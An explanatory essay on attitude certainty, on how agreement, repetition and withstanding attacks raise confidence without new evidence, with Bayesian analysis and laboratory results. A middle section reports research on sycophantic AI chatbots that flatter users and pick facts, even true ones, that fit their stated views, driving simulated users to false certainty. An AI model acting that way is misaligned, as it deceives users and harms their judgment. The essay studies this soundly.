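# Inflating attitude certainty without changing the evidence behind a belief

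## What attitude certainty is, and why lasting agreement can mislead

Attitude certainty is how sure a person feels about an opinion. Social psychologists study it because people with the same opinion can behave differently depending on how sure they are. The surer person is more likely to defend the opinion and act on it, and less likely to give it up. People often become surer when they hear that others agree with them, repeat a view, or argue for it against an opponent, even though they may have no better reason for the view than before.

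A university plans to make every student pass a new exam before graduating. On Monday, one student opposes the plan because revision would take up part of her last term and a single exam is a poor measure of several years' work. She marks a 3 on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 9 (strongly in favour), and would call herself fairly sure. On Thursday, a friend tells her that most students oppose the exam too. On Friday, she marks the same 3 and gives the same two reasons, but now she is very sure.

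### The parts of an opinion

The student's rating of 3 measures her attitude. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, a handbook chapter on the field, define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of something, such as a policy, another person or an idea. Extremity is the distance of that evaluation from neutral, which is 5 on the student's scale. If her friend's news had moved her from 3 to 1, her attitude would have become more extreme. But only her certainty changed, so a survey that asked only for her opinion would have shown no change between Monday and Friday.

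Zakary Tormala, a psychologist at Stanford's business school, gave a simpler example in an interview with MacBride (2015). Two travellers both rate an airline 3 out of 10. One has flown with it many times and never had a good flight, while the other has flown with it once and knows that the next flight might be better. The first traveller should be more certain, having far more evidence. The student's case is odder because her certainty rose while her reasons stayed the same.

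Certainty has two parts. Clarity is feeling sure what one's view is, and correctness is feeling sure that the view is right. On Monday, the student may have been sure what she thought and still have wondered whether she was just being selfish about her last term. Learning that others agree mainly affects correctness, while repeating a view mainly affects clarity.

Attitude strength is how far an attitude lasts, resists attack and guides what a person thinks and does. Certainty is one predictor of strength, along with extremity, importance, knowledge and how quickly the attitude comes to mind. These predictors correlate only modestly with one another, and Tormala and Rucker warn against treating any of them as strength itself. For example, the psychologist William McGuire found in the 1960s that people endorsed truisms such as the value of daily toothbrushing in extreme terms, but gave way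 easily when someone argued the other side, because they had no practice in defending them.

### How people judge their own views

Attitude certainty is how sure a person is that their opinion is right, such as the opinion that the exam is a bad idea. Psychologists call certainty metacognitive because it is a judgment about one's own thinking. Researchers can test how much a person knows with a quiz and time how fast an opinion comes to mind, but they have no such objective measure of certainty, so they have to ask people how sure they are.

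People answer partly from metacognitive cues, which are things they notice about a belief or their own thinking and read as signs that the belief is right. The friend's news was such a cue for the student. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (Rucker, Tormala and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of how people read these cues. It proposes that people appraise the information behind a view in five ways, and also consult how it feels to hold and use the view. They become surer if the result impresses them and less sure if it disappoints them. Their certainty doesn't change if the result does neither, or if they never appraise the view.

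| Appraisal | What the person asks | What the student might think on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Is my information true? | So many others came to the same conclusion. |
| Completeness | Do I know enough, and have I thought enough? | If there were a good case for the exam, somebody would have made it by now. |
| Relevance | Does it bear on the matter itself? | My reasons are about the exam, whatever I think of the dean. |
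| Legitimacy | Is it fair to count this? | I am not against it merely because of who proposed it. |
| Importance | Does it carry much weight? | Losing most of a term is a serious cost. |
| Feeling ("affective validation") | Does the view feel right? | It came to me at once, and I am comfortable saying it. |

Any of these answers can change while the information stays the same. In a study by Barden and Petty (2008), which Tormala and Rucker review, participants listed their thoughts on an issue. The experimenters then told some of them that they had listed more thoughts than most people, and others that they had listed fewer. Those who heard "more" believed they had thought harder about the issue and felt surer of their view. Tiredness can have a similar effect. Wan and colleagues (2010) found that, compared with fresh readers, mentally depleted readers of a toothpaste advertisement believed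 they had read it more thoroughly and were more certain of their opinions of the product.

Certainty can fall in the same way. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr (1992) gave all their participants the same kind of incomplete description of a bicycle, but first prompted some of them to think about a feature it left out. Those participants were less sure of their opinion. Their lower certainty seems sensible, since the description did lack that information and the other participants had overlooked the gap. Rucker and colleagues also cite Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), who found that confidence kept rising with the amount of information even when the extra information did not improve accuracy.

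The same cue can also affect people's certainty differently, depending on what they take it to mean. Tormala, Clarkson and Henderson (2011) asked people for their view on an unfamiliar topic, then gave them false feedback about how long they had taken. Participants who believed that careful thought leads to better judgment became surer when told they had been slow, while those who trusted gut reactions became surer when told they had been quick. This is good evidence that people infer their certainty from a cue, rather than the cue setting it directly.

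Of the six appraisals, accuracy and completeness have many experiments supporting them, but Rucker and colleagues concede that relevance, legitimacy and importance have fewer. They also say their idea that some appraisals outrank others is speculative. In one of the better tests of legitimacy, Tormala, DeSensi and Petty (2007) used false feedback to persuade participants that they had rejected a message only because a minority backed it, and that this was an improper reason. These participants ended up the least sure of their views.

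Appraising one's own view takes effort, so Rucker and colleagues expect these effects mostly in people who are motivated and able to think about it. In one experiment, a message presented as weighing both sides made readers more certain only if they enjoyed thinking, so being thoughtful does not obviously protect people against a misleading cue.

The appraisal account leaves open whether the student *ought* to be surer. Rucker and colleagues point out that overconfidence has a clear meaning for facts, since a person can be confident that smoking does not affect cancer and be wrong, but a much less clear one for likes and dislikes. Views on policy and morals fall somewhere in between, because they usually depend on factual claims. For these views, warranted confidence is confidence no higher than the person's evidence supports, including whatever a cue really shows. Manufactured certainty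 is a gain in certainty from a cue that is false or uninformative, or that the person gives more weight than it deserves. Some of the student's gain may be warranted if the friend had a proper poll in mind, but none of it is if the friend made the figure up, though it would feel exactly the same to her.

### From Festinger to four sources of certainty

The idea that people use one another to check their opinions goes back to the psychologist Leon Festinger. In 1950, according to the biographical memoir *Leon Festinger*, he wrote about how people use social comparison to establish that their beliefs are correct. *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (Festinger, 1954) then proposed that people have a general drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. On this theory, people prefer an objective check when they can get one, as when a buyer looks at whether a bicycle has the gears she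 needs. Otherwise, they turn to what other people think. For example, people largely lack an objective check on the merits of a graduation exam until somebody has tried it.

Later researchers showed that certainty mattered for behaviour. Fazio and Zanna (1978) found that undergraduates' attitudes towards taking part in psychology experiments better predicted who took part when the students were certain of those attitudes. But as late as 1995, the reviewers Gross, Holtz and Miller complained that seventy years of work had not produced a satisfying account of where certainty came from.

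In *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger*, Tormala and Petty (2002) proposed that people notice when they resist an argument and draw a conclusion from their resistance. In their experiments, participants who resisted an attack on their view became more certain of it, but only when they believed the attack was strong. The attack had failed by the usual measure, since nobody's attitude had moved towards it, but a researcher who measured only attitudes would have missed the increase in certainty.

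In 2015 Tormala gave MacBride a list of four sources of certainty: consensus, repetition, ease and defending one's view. He offered it as advice for managers and marketers, and his examples take little effort to carry out. To show consensus, a company might follow a customer's good rating with a message that 88% of respondents agree. To prompt repetition, a colleague might say, "Tell her what you told me earlier." To make a policy feel easy to support, someone might ask for only two arguments in its favour, because people asked for many more struggle to find them and then trust their arguments less. To get someone to defend a view, Tormala suggested pushing back gently or playing devil's advocate.

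None of these steps has to give the person a new argument. Some can still be useful, since an 88% figure gives some information if it is true, and someone who has to answer an objection may discover a better reason for their belief. But certainty can increase even if the figure is false and the person discovers no better reason.

### Why researchers ask twice

To find out what people really think, and not just what they happened to say that day, a researcher can ask them the same question again after a delay and see whether they give the same answer. This is called a stability retest. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the need for it with a doctor who wants medical resources spread equally across hospitals on one day and concentrated where they treat the most patients on the next, though nothing relevant has changed. Nobody could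 say which policy the doctor prefers, or whether the doctor prefers either. The paper raises this problem because designers of AI systems often collect people's moral judgments to guide those systems, and almost always collect them only once.

Their own retests support this worry. Over two weeks and up to ten sessions, participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and some pairs reappeared many times in a different layout. In the larger study, with 82 recruits, answers to the easy pairs were about 99% consistent. On pairs that divided the participants, people departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time across the two studies. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions, and found changes 6–20% of the time on average. They caution that some changes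 come from fatigue or wandering attention and deserve no weight, but others come from reflection, and a system that follows people's values should respect those.

So although an answer that flips overnight is poor evidence of a considered view, a steady answer isn't necessarily good evidence of one. Keswani and colleagues found that participants whose choices drew on fewer of the eight patient features tended to give steadier answers. Some of them may have settled on a simple principle after much thought, while others may just have ignored most of what was on the page. The retest can't distinguish between these groups because both give steady answers.

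Certainty raises a similar problem because it may hold an attitude in place. Rucker and colleagues suggest three ways this could happen. A person who is very sure may demand more evidence before changing her mind, look harder for faults in the other side's case, or feel no need to read any further. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, by Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, describes the support for this effect as mixed. But if certainty has this effect even some of the time, whatever raises the student's certainty on Thursday also helps her pass a retest a month later, whether or not the friend told her the truth.

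Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of considered opinions last a month, compared with 60% of casual opinions and 85% of opinions that somebody has propped up with a false poll. If a researcher starts with even odds that an opinion is considered or casual, getting the same answer a month later raises the probability that it is considered to 60%, a modest but useful gain. If the alternative is a propped-up opinion, the same result raises that probability from 50% to only about 51%. The retest therefore helps screen out casual opinions but is close to useless for detecting propped-up ones.

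### Why conversational AI matters here

Friends, polls and advertisers already supply people with cues of this kind, but a conversational AI system can tailor them to each user. The main concern is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the facts support. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several forms that researchers have studied: agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in a personal conflict, backing their existing political views, and failing to question how they describe a situation when they ask for advice.

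A chatbot could supply all four of Tormala's sources of certainty in one conversation. If the student types out her objections to the exam, the chatbot may tell her that she is right and that many educators share her concern. It may restate her view in better prose than her own and invite her to develop it, so that she goes over it several times. It can also supply, within seconds, arguments that she would have struggled to find. If she asks for the other side, it may give her an objection weak enough to refute, and she may take some credit for refuting it. A classmate who favours the exam could have a similar conversation supporting the opposite view, and both could come away more certain. A campus poll could hardly do that, since it gives both of them the same figure.

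In such a conversation, the system might give the student selected evidence, meaning true information chosen because it fits what she already believes, such as three real studies in which exams did harm and none in which they helped. She would learn something, but she could still become more confident than the evidence justifies. Flattery may not be necessary to raise confidence. In the user studies of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people's confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale after they discussed an issue with an AI system, and the rise did not differ significantly between the more and less sycophantic versions.

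## Theory: when a rise in confidence is warranted

A cue warrants more confidence in a view only if the person was more likely to encounter it if the view is right than if it is wrong. For example, a student who opposes a new exam may hear that most of her classmates oppose it too. If she would have been just as likely to hear this had the exam been a good idea, she has no reason to become more confident. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, uses this comparison to calculate how much confidence should change.

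### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. Someone who is 60% sure of her view gives odds of 60 to 40 that it is right, or 1.5 to 1. When a cue arrives, she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the cue if the view is right divided by its chance if the view is wrong:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × (chance of the cue if right ÷ chance of the cue if wrong)

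A ratio of 1 leaves her belief unchanged, and a ratio of 3 triples the odds. To get back to a probability, she divides the odds by the odds plus one, so odds of 3 to 1 become 3/4, or 75%.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a paper on how far language models should defer to their users, uses Bayes' rule as an idealised reference. The rule gives how much a person's belief should change, given their starting confidence and exactly how informative the source is. People seldom know either, and the numbers below are invented. But a rough comparison with the rule is often enough, because the worst mistakes come from treating a likelihood ratio close to 1 as if it were large.

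### Surviving an attack

Suppose the student is 60% sure that the exam is a bad idea, and a lecturer gives her the best case for it. She has a 90% chance of still holding her view afterwards if she is right, but only a 30% chance if she is wrong, since a good case would usually expose her mistake. If she does still hold it, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3, so her odds go from 1.5 to 4.5 and her confidence should rise to about 82%. She may have learned nothing new about exams, but holding out is itself evidence that she is right.

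Now suppose the lecturer merely grumbles that students are lazy. She would keep her view 98% of the time if she is right and 95% of the time if she is wrong. The ratio is about 1.03, so her confidence should rise from 60% to about 61%.

If somebody tells her that the grumble was the strongest case anyone has made for the exam, she will apply the ratio for a strong attack and end up at 82%, although what happened supports only 61%. Her arithmetic is correct, but the extra 21 points are manufactured certainty. Tormala and Petty set up a similar situation in their 2002 experiments, where all the participants read the same message but only some believed it was strong.

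A strong attack can be just as uninformative if the student would never have changed her mind. If she is wrong, her chance of holding out is again close to 1, this time because of her rather than the lecturer. To know how much her resistance should raise her confidence, she has to judge both the quality of the attack and her own willingness to change her mind.

The lazy attack lacks what the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls severity. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) argues that data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with the data and would very likely have done worse if it were false. She adds that a sincere effort to find flaws is not enough. A student who listens to the grumbling lecturer with a perfectly open mind still hasn't tested her view much.

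Mayo also doubts that likelihood ratios can do this alone, at least as statisticians commonly use them, partly because a ratio may compare a hypothesis with a single poor rival. Seeing one white swan rules out the claim that all swans are black, so it supports the claim that 90% of swans are white infinitely better than that rival. But it hardly helps anyone decide whether the true figure is 90% or 30%. The student makes this mistake if she refutes "students are lazy" and treats that as refuting every argument for the exam, including the better one that coursework lets some weak students through. In her calculation, "wrong" has to cover every way she could be wrong.

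She also objects that researchers who try many analyses and report the most impressive one can get a large ratio for an effect that doesn't exist, because the usual calculation doesn't account for how they got the data. A Bayesian can deal with at least some of these cases by describing the evidence more fully. If the student's source only passes on studies in which exams did harm, the cue is "this source showed me a study in which an exam did harm", and the student would have seen such a study whatever exams usually do.

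### Agreement and repetition

Consensus works the same way. Suppose the student starts at 50%, and each person she asks gives the right answer 60% of the time. One person's agreement multiplies her odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. If five people reached the same answer independently, her odds are multiplied by 1.5 five times, to about 7.6 to 1, or 88%. But if four of them copied the fifth, the five answers count as one opinion and warrant only 60%, so if she doesn't know about the copying, she will be 28 percentage points too confident.

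| Who has spoken | Likelihood ratio | Warranted confidence from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| One person in favour | 1.5 | 60% |
| Two independent people in favour | 2.25 | 69% |
| Five independent people in favour | 7.6 | 88% |
| Five in favour, four of whom copied the first | 1.5 | 60% |
| The same five in favour, two independent people against | 0.67 | 40% |

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) proved in *Experts* that a copied opinion adds no evidence. Suppose a listener knows that X believes a claim, then learns that Y does too. The likelihood ratio for both opinions together is the ratio for X's opinion multiplied by a second ratio: the chance that Y would agree with X if the claim is true, divided by the chance that Y would agree with X if it is false. If X is a guru and Y a blind follower, Y is certain to agree in both cases, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's opinion should not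 change the listener's confidence.

The proof also applies when Y only sometimes follows X, so occasional disagreement doesn't prove that Y is independent. If Y goes along with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, Y's agreement still adds no evidence as long as the percentage is the same whether the claim is true or false.

Repeating one's own view is the simplest case. If the student says on Monday that the exam is a bad idea, she will probably say so again on Tuesday whether or not it is. The ratio is therefore 1, and it stays at 1 even if a chatbot restates her view in better prose. Repetition can give her a better reason only if something else happens too, such as noticing a gap in her argument and filling it.

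Many people's opinions can also count as a single opinion even if nobody copied anyone. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from the way it struts, and one woman, Dawn, who uses its head movements. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. The millions say that one chicken is male, and Dawn says that it is female. A bystander should be 50% confident that it is male, because anyone who knew one strut-watcher's verdict could have predicted all the others. Barnett's proposed general test of complete dependence is whether, given the first opinion, one could have been certain of the second in advance.

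The student's classmates may be more like the strut-watchers than she thinks. If all of them judge the exam by how it would affect their own last term, most of them would oppose it even if it were a good idea. The friend's news could then be accurate and still warrant only a small rise in her confidence.

### Examples that fit what the user said

A chatbot can cause a similar problem by choosing examples that match the user's opinion. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) derive from four assumptions what would happen to a user who always follows Bayes' rule but does not know that the chatbot chooses examples this way.

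1. The user has seen some initial data, d0, and gives each hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d0).
2. She tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h*, which she picks with a probability equal to her belief in it. If she is 60% sure that compulsory exams do harm, she says so 60% of the time.
3. An unbiased chatbot would ignore h* and draw an example, d1, from the world as it is. The sycophantic chatbot draws d1 from p(d | h*), the examples one would expect to see if h* were true.
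4. She takes d1 for an ordinary example. She multiplies each p(h | d0) by p(d1 | h), then divides by the total so that her probabilities again add up to 1.

To find her average belief after one example, Batista and Griffiths average over every hypothesis she might have stated and every example she might then have received. The overall chance of receiving a particular d1 is the sum, over all the hypotheses she might state, of p(d1 | h*) × p(h* | d0). Call this sum S. The total by which she divides in step 4 is also S, because it adds up the same products. So the average is:

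average new belief in h = sum over all d1 of [p(d1 | h) × p(h | d0) ÷ S] × S = p(h | d0)

The two S terms cancel, leaving her old belief multiplied by the sum of the chances of all the possible examples under h. That sum is 1, so her average belief does not change, nor will it in later rounds, by the same reasoning.

But individual users' confidence does change. Suppose 100 users are each 60% sure that exams do harm and 40% sure that they help. Suppose also that a typical study finds harm 75% of the time if exams do harm, and 25% of the time if they help. About 60 users tell the chatbot that exams do harm, and 45 of them receive a study that finds harm. About 40 say that exams help, and 10 of them receive a study that finds harm. Confidence that exams do harm rises to 82% among the 55 users whose study found harm and falls to 33% among the 45 whose study found a benefit, which leaves the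 average at exactly 60%.

As the conversation continues, each user receives more and more examples that fit her stated view. Eventually about 60 users are almost certain that exams do harm and about 40 are almost certain that they help, whatever exams really do. A survey that tracked only the average opinion would show no change. With an unbiased chatbot, all 100 would move towards whichever hypothesis best predicts real examples, and so towards the truth if it is among the hypotheses they consider.

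If the user knew how the chatbot picked its examples, she would see that she was equally likely to receive them whether her view was right or wrong. The likelihood ratio would be 1 and her confidence would stay at 60%, so her entire gain is unwarranted. Confidence also rose in Batista and Griffiths's experiment with a number puzzle. However, their derivation allows the chatbot to produce any example that the user's hypothesis predicts. If exams never did harm, the chatbot would soon have to invent studies, so one might hope that a truthful chatbot could not mislead anyone this way.

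### A truthful chatbot and a wary user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested that hope in a simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain why some people become very confident in outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations. Their simulated user has to judge which of two claims is true, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts by giving each a 50% probability.

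The conversation lasts 100 rounds. In each round the user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot privately looks at two relevant facts, each of which has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them. The user then updates by Bayes' rule. When it replies impartially, the chatbot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately. When it replies sycophantically, it makes whichever claim would most increase her belief in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not it is true.

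Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 and ran 10,000 conversations at each step. They counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the false claim. Each fact shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5, so she needs 12 more facts for the falsehood than for the truth to reach 99%. With an impartial chatbot, users reach that level in fewer than 1% of conversations.

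In the first set of runs, the user assumed that the chatbot was impartial. She became falsely certain more often at every level of sycophancy, even 10%, than with no sycophancy, and did so half the time when every reply was sycophantic. At that extreme, nothing she heard depended on the truth, so her final belief depended on her own early opinions. For comparison, the researchers simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, without regard to her opinion. It misled her too, but less often, because she did not feed its errors back to it in her next message.

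They then restricted the sycophantic chatbot to true facts. False certainty became rarer, but it still increased with sycophancy, and the increase was significant at sycophancy levels of 10% and above. The chatbot can still produce false certainty because its two facts point in opposite directions 48% of the time, which lets it select the one that supports the user's belief.

In these runs, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but not how often, and she tried to estimate the rate as she went along. She became falsely certain much less often than the unsuspecting user at every rate of sycophancy, but still more often than in the impartial baseline when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic. When 60% or more were sycophantic, her rate of false certainty declined, because such frequent flattery is easy to spot and she stopped listening.

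With both safeguards in place, the wary user was still more likely than at baseline to become falsely certain once at least 20% of replies were sycophantic. The truthful chatbot misled her more than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection among true facts is harder for her to detect. They compare the result with the economic finding called Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

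The unsuspecting user fits the word "ideal" in their title only in her arithmetic. She has a false belief about her source, which causes most of her error. The wary user's belief about her source is sound, so Bayes' rule limits how often she can become confident in a falsehood. If she starts at even odds, she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over all the rates of sycophancy she thought possible. A particular chatbot can mislead her more often than that average, which is how her error rate can rise. But her confidence is warranted even when she turns out to be wrong, because across those possible chatbots she is right at least 99% of the time when she is 99% sure.

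Chandra and colleagues also present their ideal reasoners as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a chatbot. This seems too strong, since a person who barely listens to the chatbot would resist it better than the unsuspecting simulated user does. The simulations show that good reasoning doesn't protect people who have misjudged their source, but they can't establish how often chatbots mislead real people.

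### When agreement and criticism are real evidence

Ordinary cues, such as expert agreement and survival of criticism, may still warrant more confidence. Most people know the age of the Earth only because those who have studied it agree, and a theory that has survived a century of attacks deserves more trust than one that nobody has examined. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill went further, arguing that even our best-founded beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

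Mill, however, thinks an opinion's survival is a reason to trust it only if critics have had every opportunity to contest it, and that a person's judgment deserves confidence only if he has sought out objections instead of avoiding them. He notes that even the Roman Catholic Church listened to a devil's advocate before it made anyone a saint. Tormala recommended that marketers use a devil's advocate to make customers surer, whereas Mill wanted an opponent who might win. In terms of the odds, such an opponent would probably change the student's mind if she were wrong.

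Consensus is stronger evidence than the proof about copying suggests, because many people who follow others also think for themselves. Barnett discusses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's (2013) argument that even a dependent opinion can add support. In one of Barnett's examples, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam but checks it first, and has a 50% chance of catching a mistake. Suppose Beth is right 60% of the time and Chad never changes a correct answer. He then always agrees with her when she is right and half the time when she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds that she is right and raises an observer's confidence in her answer from 60% to 75%. Agreement from a second person who worked alone and was also right 60% of the time would raise it only to 69%.

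How strongly a second person's agreement supports an answer depends on whether he would have disagreed if the answer had been wrong, so a copier who checks can provide better evidence than someone who has never seen the first answer. Goldman likewise counts Y's agreement as further evidence if Y hears X's reasons, thinks of objections that X never considered, and agrees only after finding that they fail.

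In a harder case from Lackey, Chad checks only that Beth is generally reliable and then copies her answer without looking at the problem. His agreement still seems to give her answer some support. Barnett replies that this support comes from Chad's good opinion of Beth, which would count just as much if he had fallen ill and missed the exam. So a friend who tells the student "I trust your judgment" and then "I agree with you" may have given her only one piece of evidence.

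In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects to Goldman's argument more broadly. He argues that the principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that this affects what we should think about rumours. The cancellation in the proof is hard to dispute if a follower was equally likely to agree whether the claim was true or false, but it is unclear how many real followers are like that. Someone who passes on a rumour may have ignored three others that sounded absurd, in which case the repetition carries a little information.

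Presuming independence would be just as risky. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a listener may assume that one expert's holding an opinion has no bearing on whether another will hold it. Goldman answered that people who work in the same field very often share influences, and that even novices could know this. Learning that most students oppose the exam therefore warrants a rise in confidence somewhere between zero and what would be warranted if each student's opinion were independent. The student can't tell how large the rise should be until she finds out how the others formed their opinions.

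Another line of defence starts from the difference between evidence about the world and evidence about one's own thinking. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, points out that a new weather forecast may require him to change his mind about tomorrow without suggesting that he reasoned badly before. Other evidence does suggest that a person has reasoned badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of Aisha, who has strong evidence that she has enough fuel to fly to Hawaii. She then learns that she may be hypoxic, or too short of oxygen to think properly. Her oxygen level has no bearing on how much fuel she has, yet it seems unreasonable for her to stay as confident as before. Philosophers still disagree about how to reconcile these two points.

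Agreement from others and surviving an attack on one's belief seem to work in the opposite direction, as signs that a person has reasoned well. If signs that Aisha has reasoned badly can rightly lower her confidence without changing her evidence about the fuel, then signs that the student has reasoned well should be able to raise her confidence without giving her a new argument about exams. So to show that a rise in confidence was unwarranted, one has to show both that the person had no new reason for her belief and that the cue was a poor guide to how well she had been thinking.

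The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes one approach in which we treat ourselves like measuring instruments and match our confidence to our expected reliability. If a thermometer reads 0°C in melting ice, we have some reason to trust it, unless it is stuck at 0. Similarly, withstanding a weak attack gives the student no reason to be more confident in her view if she would have kept it whether or not it was right.

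Ignoring such cues altogether would also be a mistake. A student who decided never to be swayed by agreement would discard independent reports along with copied ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* describes a similar difficulty in language models, where unwanted agreement with the user and useful learning from the user rely on partly overlapping internal components, so training a model to stop the unwanted agreement risks damaging its ability to learn from the user.

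### Views without an answer key

Bayes' rule applies only to claims that can be right or wrong, and "the exam is a bad idea" may not be one. In a footnote to *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, Rucker and colleagues give this as their reason for studying only what makes people feel more certain, and not whether they are overconfident.

If a student likes coffee, hearing that five friends like it too does not seem to make her taste any more correct. But she may still be unsure what her taste is, and another cup may settle that. Similarly, someone who finds herself saying the same thing to several people may learn what she really thinks, so repetition can warrant more clarity about her view but not more confidence that it is correct. A questionnaire that asks only "How certain are you?" does not separate the two, so it could make a harmless gain in clarity look like unwarranted confidence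 that the view is correct.

The facts behind a policy view limit how sure anyone can reasonably be of it. The student opposes the exam partly because she believes that a single exam is a poor measure of several years' work, which researchers could check. Suppose she is 70% sure of this and would drop her opposition if it were false. She can't then reasonably be 95% sure that the exam is a bad idea, however she weighs her last term against the value of a more trustworthy degree, because her confidence in the view can't reasonably exceed her confidence in a fact it depends on. This makes it possible to identify some overconfidence without settling any moral question.

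Weighing the evidence is harder for moral questions. If they have true answers, Bayes' rule applies to them too, but nobody has a list of past moral questions with known answers to check how often a person is right. If they don't have true answers, the student can still count her view as "right" if she would keep it after hearing all the relevant facts and the best arguments on both sides. Surviving a strong attack is good evidence that she would keep it, and other people's agreement is evidence to the extent that they share her basic values.

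It may also be possible to judge her confidence without deciding what makes a moral view right, by asking whether she would remain as confident after learning how that confidence was produced. Suppose the friend admits that he made up the claim about most students. If the student then goes back to being fairly sure, as she was on Monday, she herself is treating the extra certainty as unfounded. Experimenters can ask participants this question when they debrief them. The legitimacy experiment by Tormala, DeSensi and Petty suggests that people already reason in something like this way.

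This test can easily count too many beliefs as unwarranted. Mill remarked that the same causes which make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. If learning that should destroy the man's confidence, few moral views could be held with confidence, since upbringing shaped nearly everyone's. It seems better to ask whether the process would have produced the same confidence if the view had been wrong, which in effect applies the likelihood ratio again. An invented poll certainly would have, and an upbringing may well have, but an argument with a capable opponent probably would not.

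Passing the test doesn't prove much either. A stubborn person stays confident whatever she learns about the source of her confidence, and someone who has been sure for months may have collected new arguments only because she was sure. Chandra and colleagues mention two real chatbot users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who continued to spiral even though their transcripts show that they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy.

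Losing confidence is more informative, provided the person has heard a fair account of where it came from. Suppose a company shows a customer a genuine figure of 88% agreement and later tells her only that it did so to make her more certain. She might lose all the certainty she had gained, including the part that the figure justified. A fair account would also tell her that the figure was real and how the company had collected it.

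## Laboratory experiments on withstanding an attack

Tormala and Petty's 2002 experiments show how far the label on an argument can change people's certainty after they reject it.

### One message, two labels

The undergraduate participants read that their university might introduce a comprehensive exam in the final year, and that anyone who failed would have to retake and pass it before graduating. Tormala and Petty told the students they were gathering reactions for the university, and asked each one for an opinion and a list of counterarguments. The message in favour of the exam contained four claims: grades would improve, graduates would earn higher starting salaries, the university would be joining a national trend, and students could compare their scores with those at other universities.

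One group heard that these were the university's strongest arguments. Another heard that the arguments were weak and that the researchers wanted reactions to every kind of point people might raise. A control group learned about the policy, then read an unrelated article and listed no counterarguments. All three groups rated their attitudes and how certain they were of them.

Tormala and Petty's chapter in Knowles and Linn's *Resistance and Persuasion* (2004) gives the results of the first two studies. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which show how much the students' answers varied.

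| | "Strong" label | "Weak" label | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: attitude | 5.03 (1.91) | 4.91 (1.80) | 4.82 (1.52) |
| Study 1: certainty | 6.16 (1.95) | 4.33 (1.91) | 5.10 (1.79) |
| Study 2: attitude | 4.81 (1.86) | 4.96 (1.73) | 4.68 (1.96) |
| Study 2: certainty | 5.39 (1.73) | 4.78 (1.11) | 4.83 (1.20) |
| Study 2: correlation of attitude with voting intention | .89 | .72 | .68 |

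In both studies, attitudes did not differ significantly between the groups, but the students who believed they had faced a strong message were significantly more certain of their attitudes than the others.

To compare results across studies, researchers often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the groups were equal in size, the gap in certainty between the "strong" and "weak" groups was 0.95 standard deviations in Study 1 and 0.42 in Study 2, and the gap between the "strong" and control groups was 0.57 and 0.38, respectively.

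Some of the gap between the labels in Study 1 may reflect a loss of certainty in the "weak" group, which scored 0.77 points below the control group, although that difference was not significant. In Study 2, the "weak" and control groups scored almost the same. The control group is an imperfect baseline because its members neither read the message nor argued against it. Only the comparison between the two labels isolates the effect of what the students believed about the message.

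Study 1 probably had only about 25 to 45 students in each group, since a difference of 1.06 points was significant and a difference of 0.77 was not. The same reasoning suggests that Study 2 had at least 45 in each group, so its smaller effect is likely to be the better estimate. In groups as small as those in Study 1, average attitudes could also have differed by half a point without reaching significance.

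The word "resisted" also calls for caution. If Tormala and Petty measured attitudes on the same nine-point scale as voting intentions, averages of 4.7 to 5.0 mean that the typical student was close to neutral. Answers varied widely, so some students must have leaned towards the exam from the start and had little to resist.

Students in Study 2 said how they would vote if the exam policy were put before undergraduates. Their attitudes accounted for about 79% of the variation in voting intentions in the "strong" group, 52% in the "weak" group and 46% in the control group (the squares of the correlations in the table). So students who believed they had withstood a strong attack were more likely to say they would vote in line with their opinion. But they stated these intentions in the same session, and nobody actually voted.

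### What the students seem to have inferred

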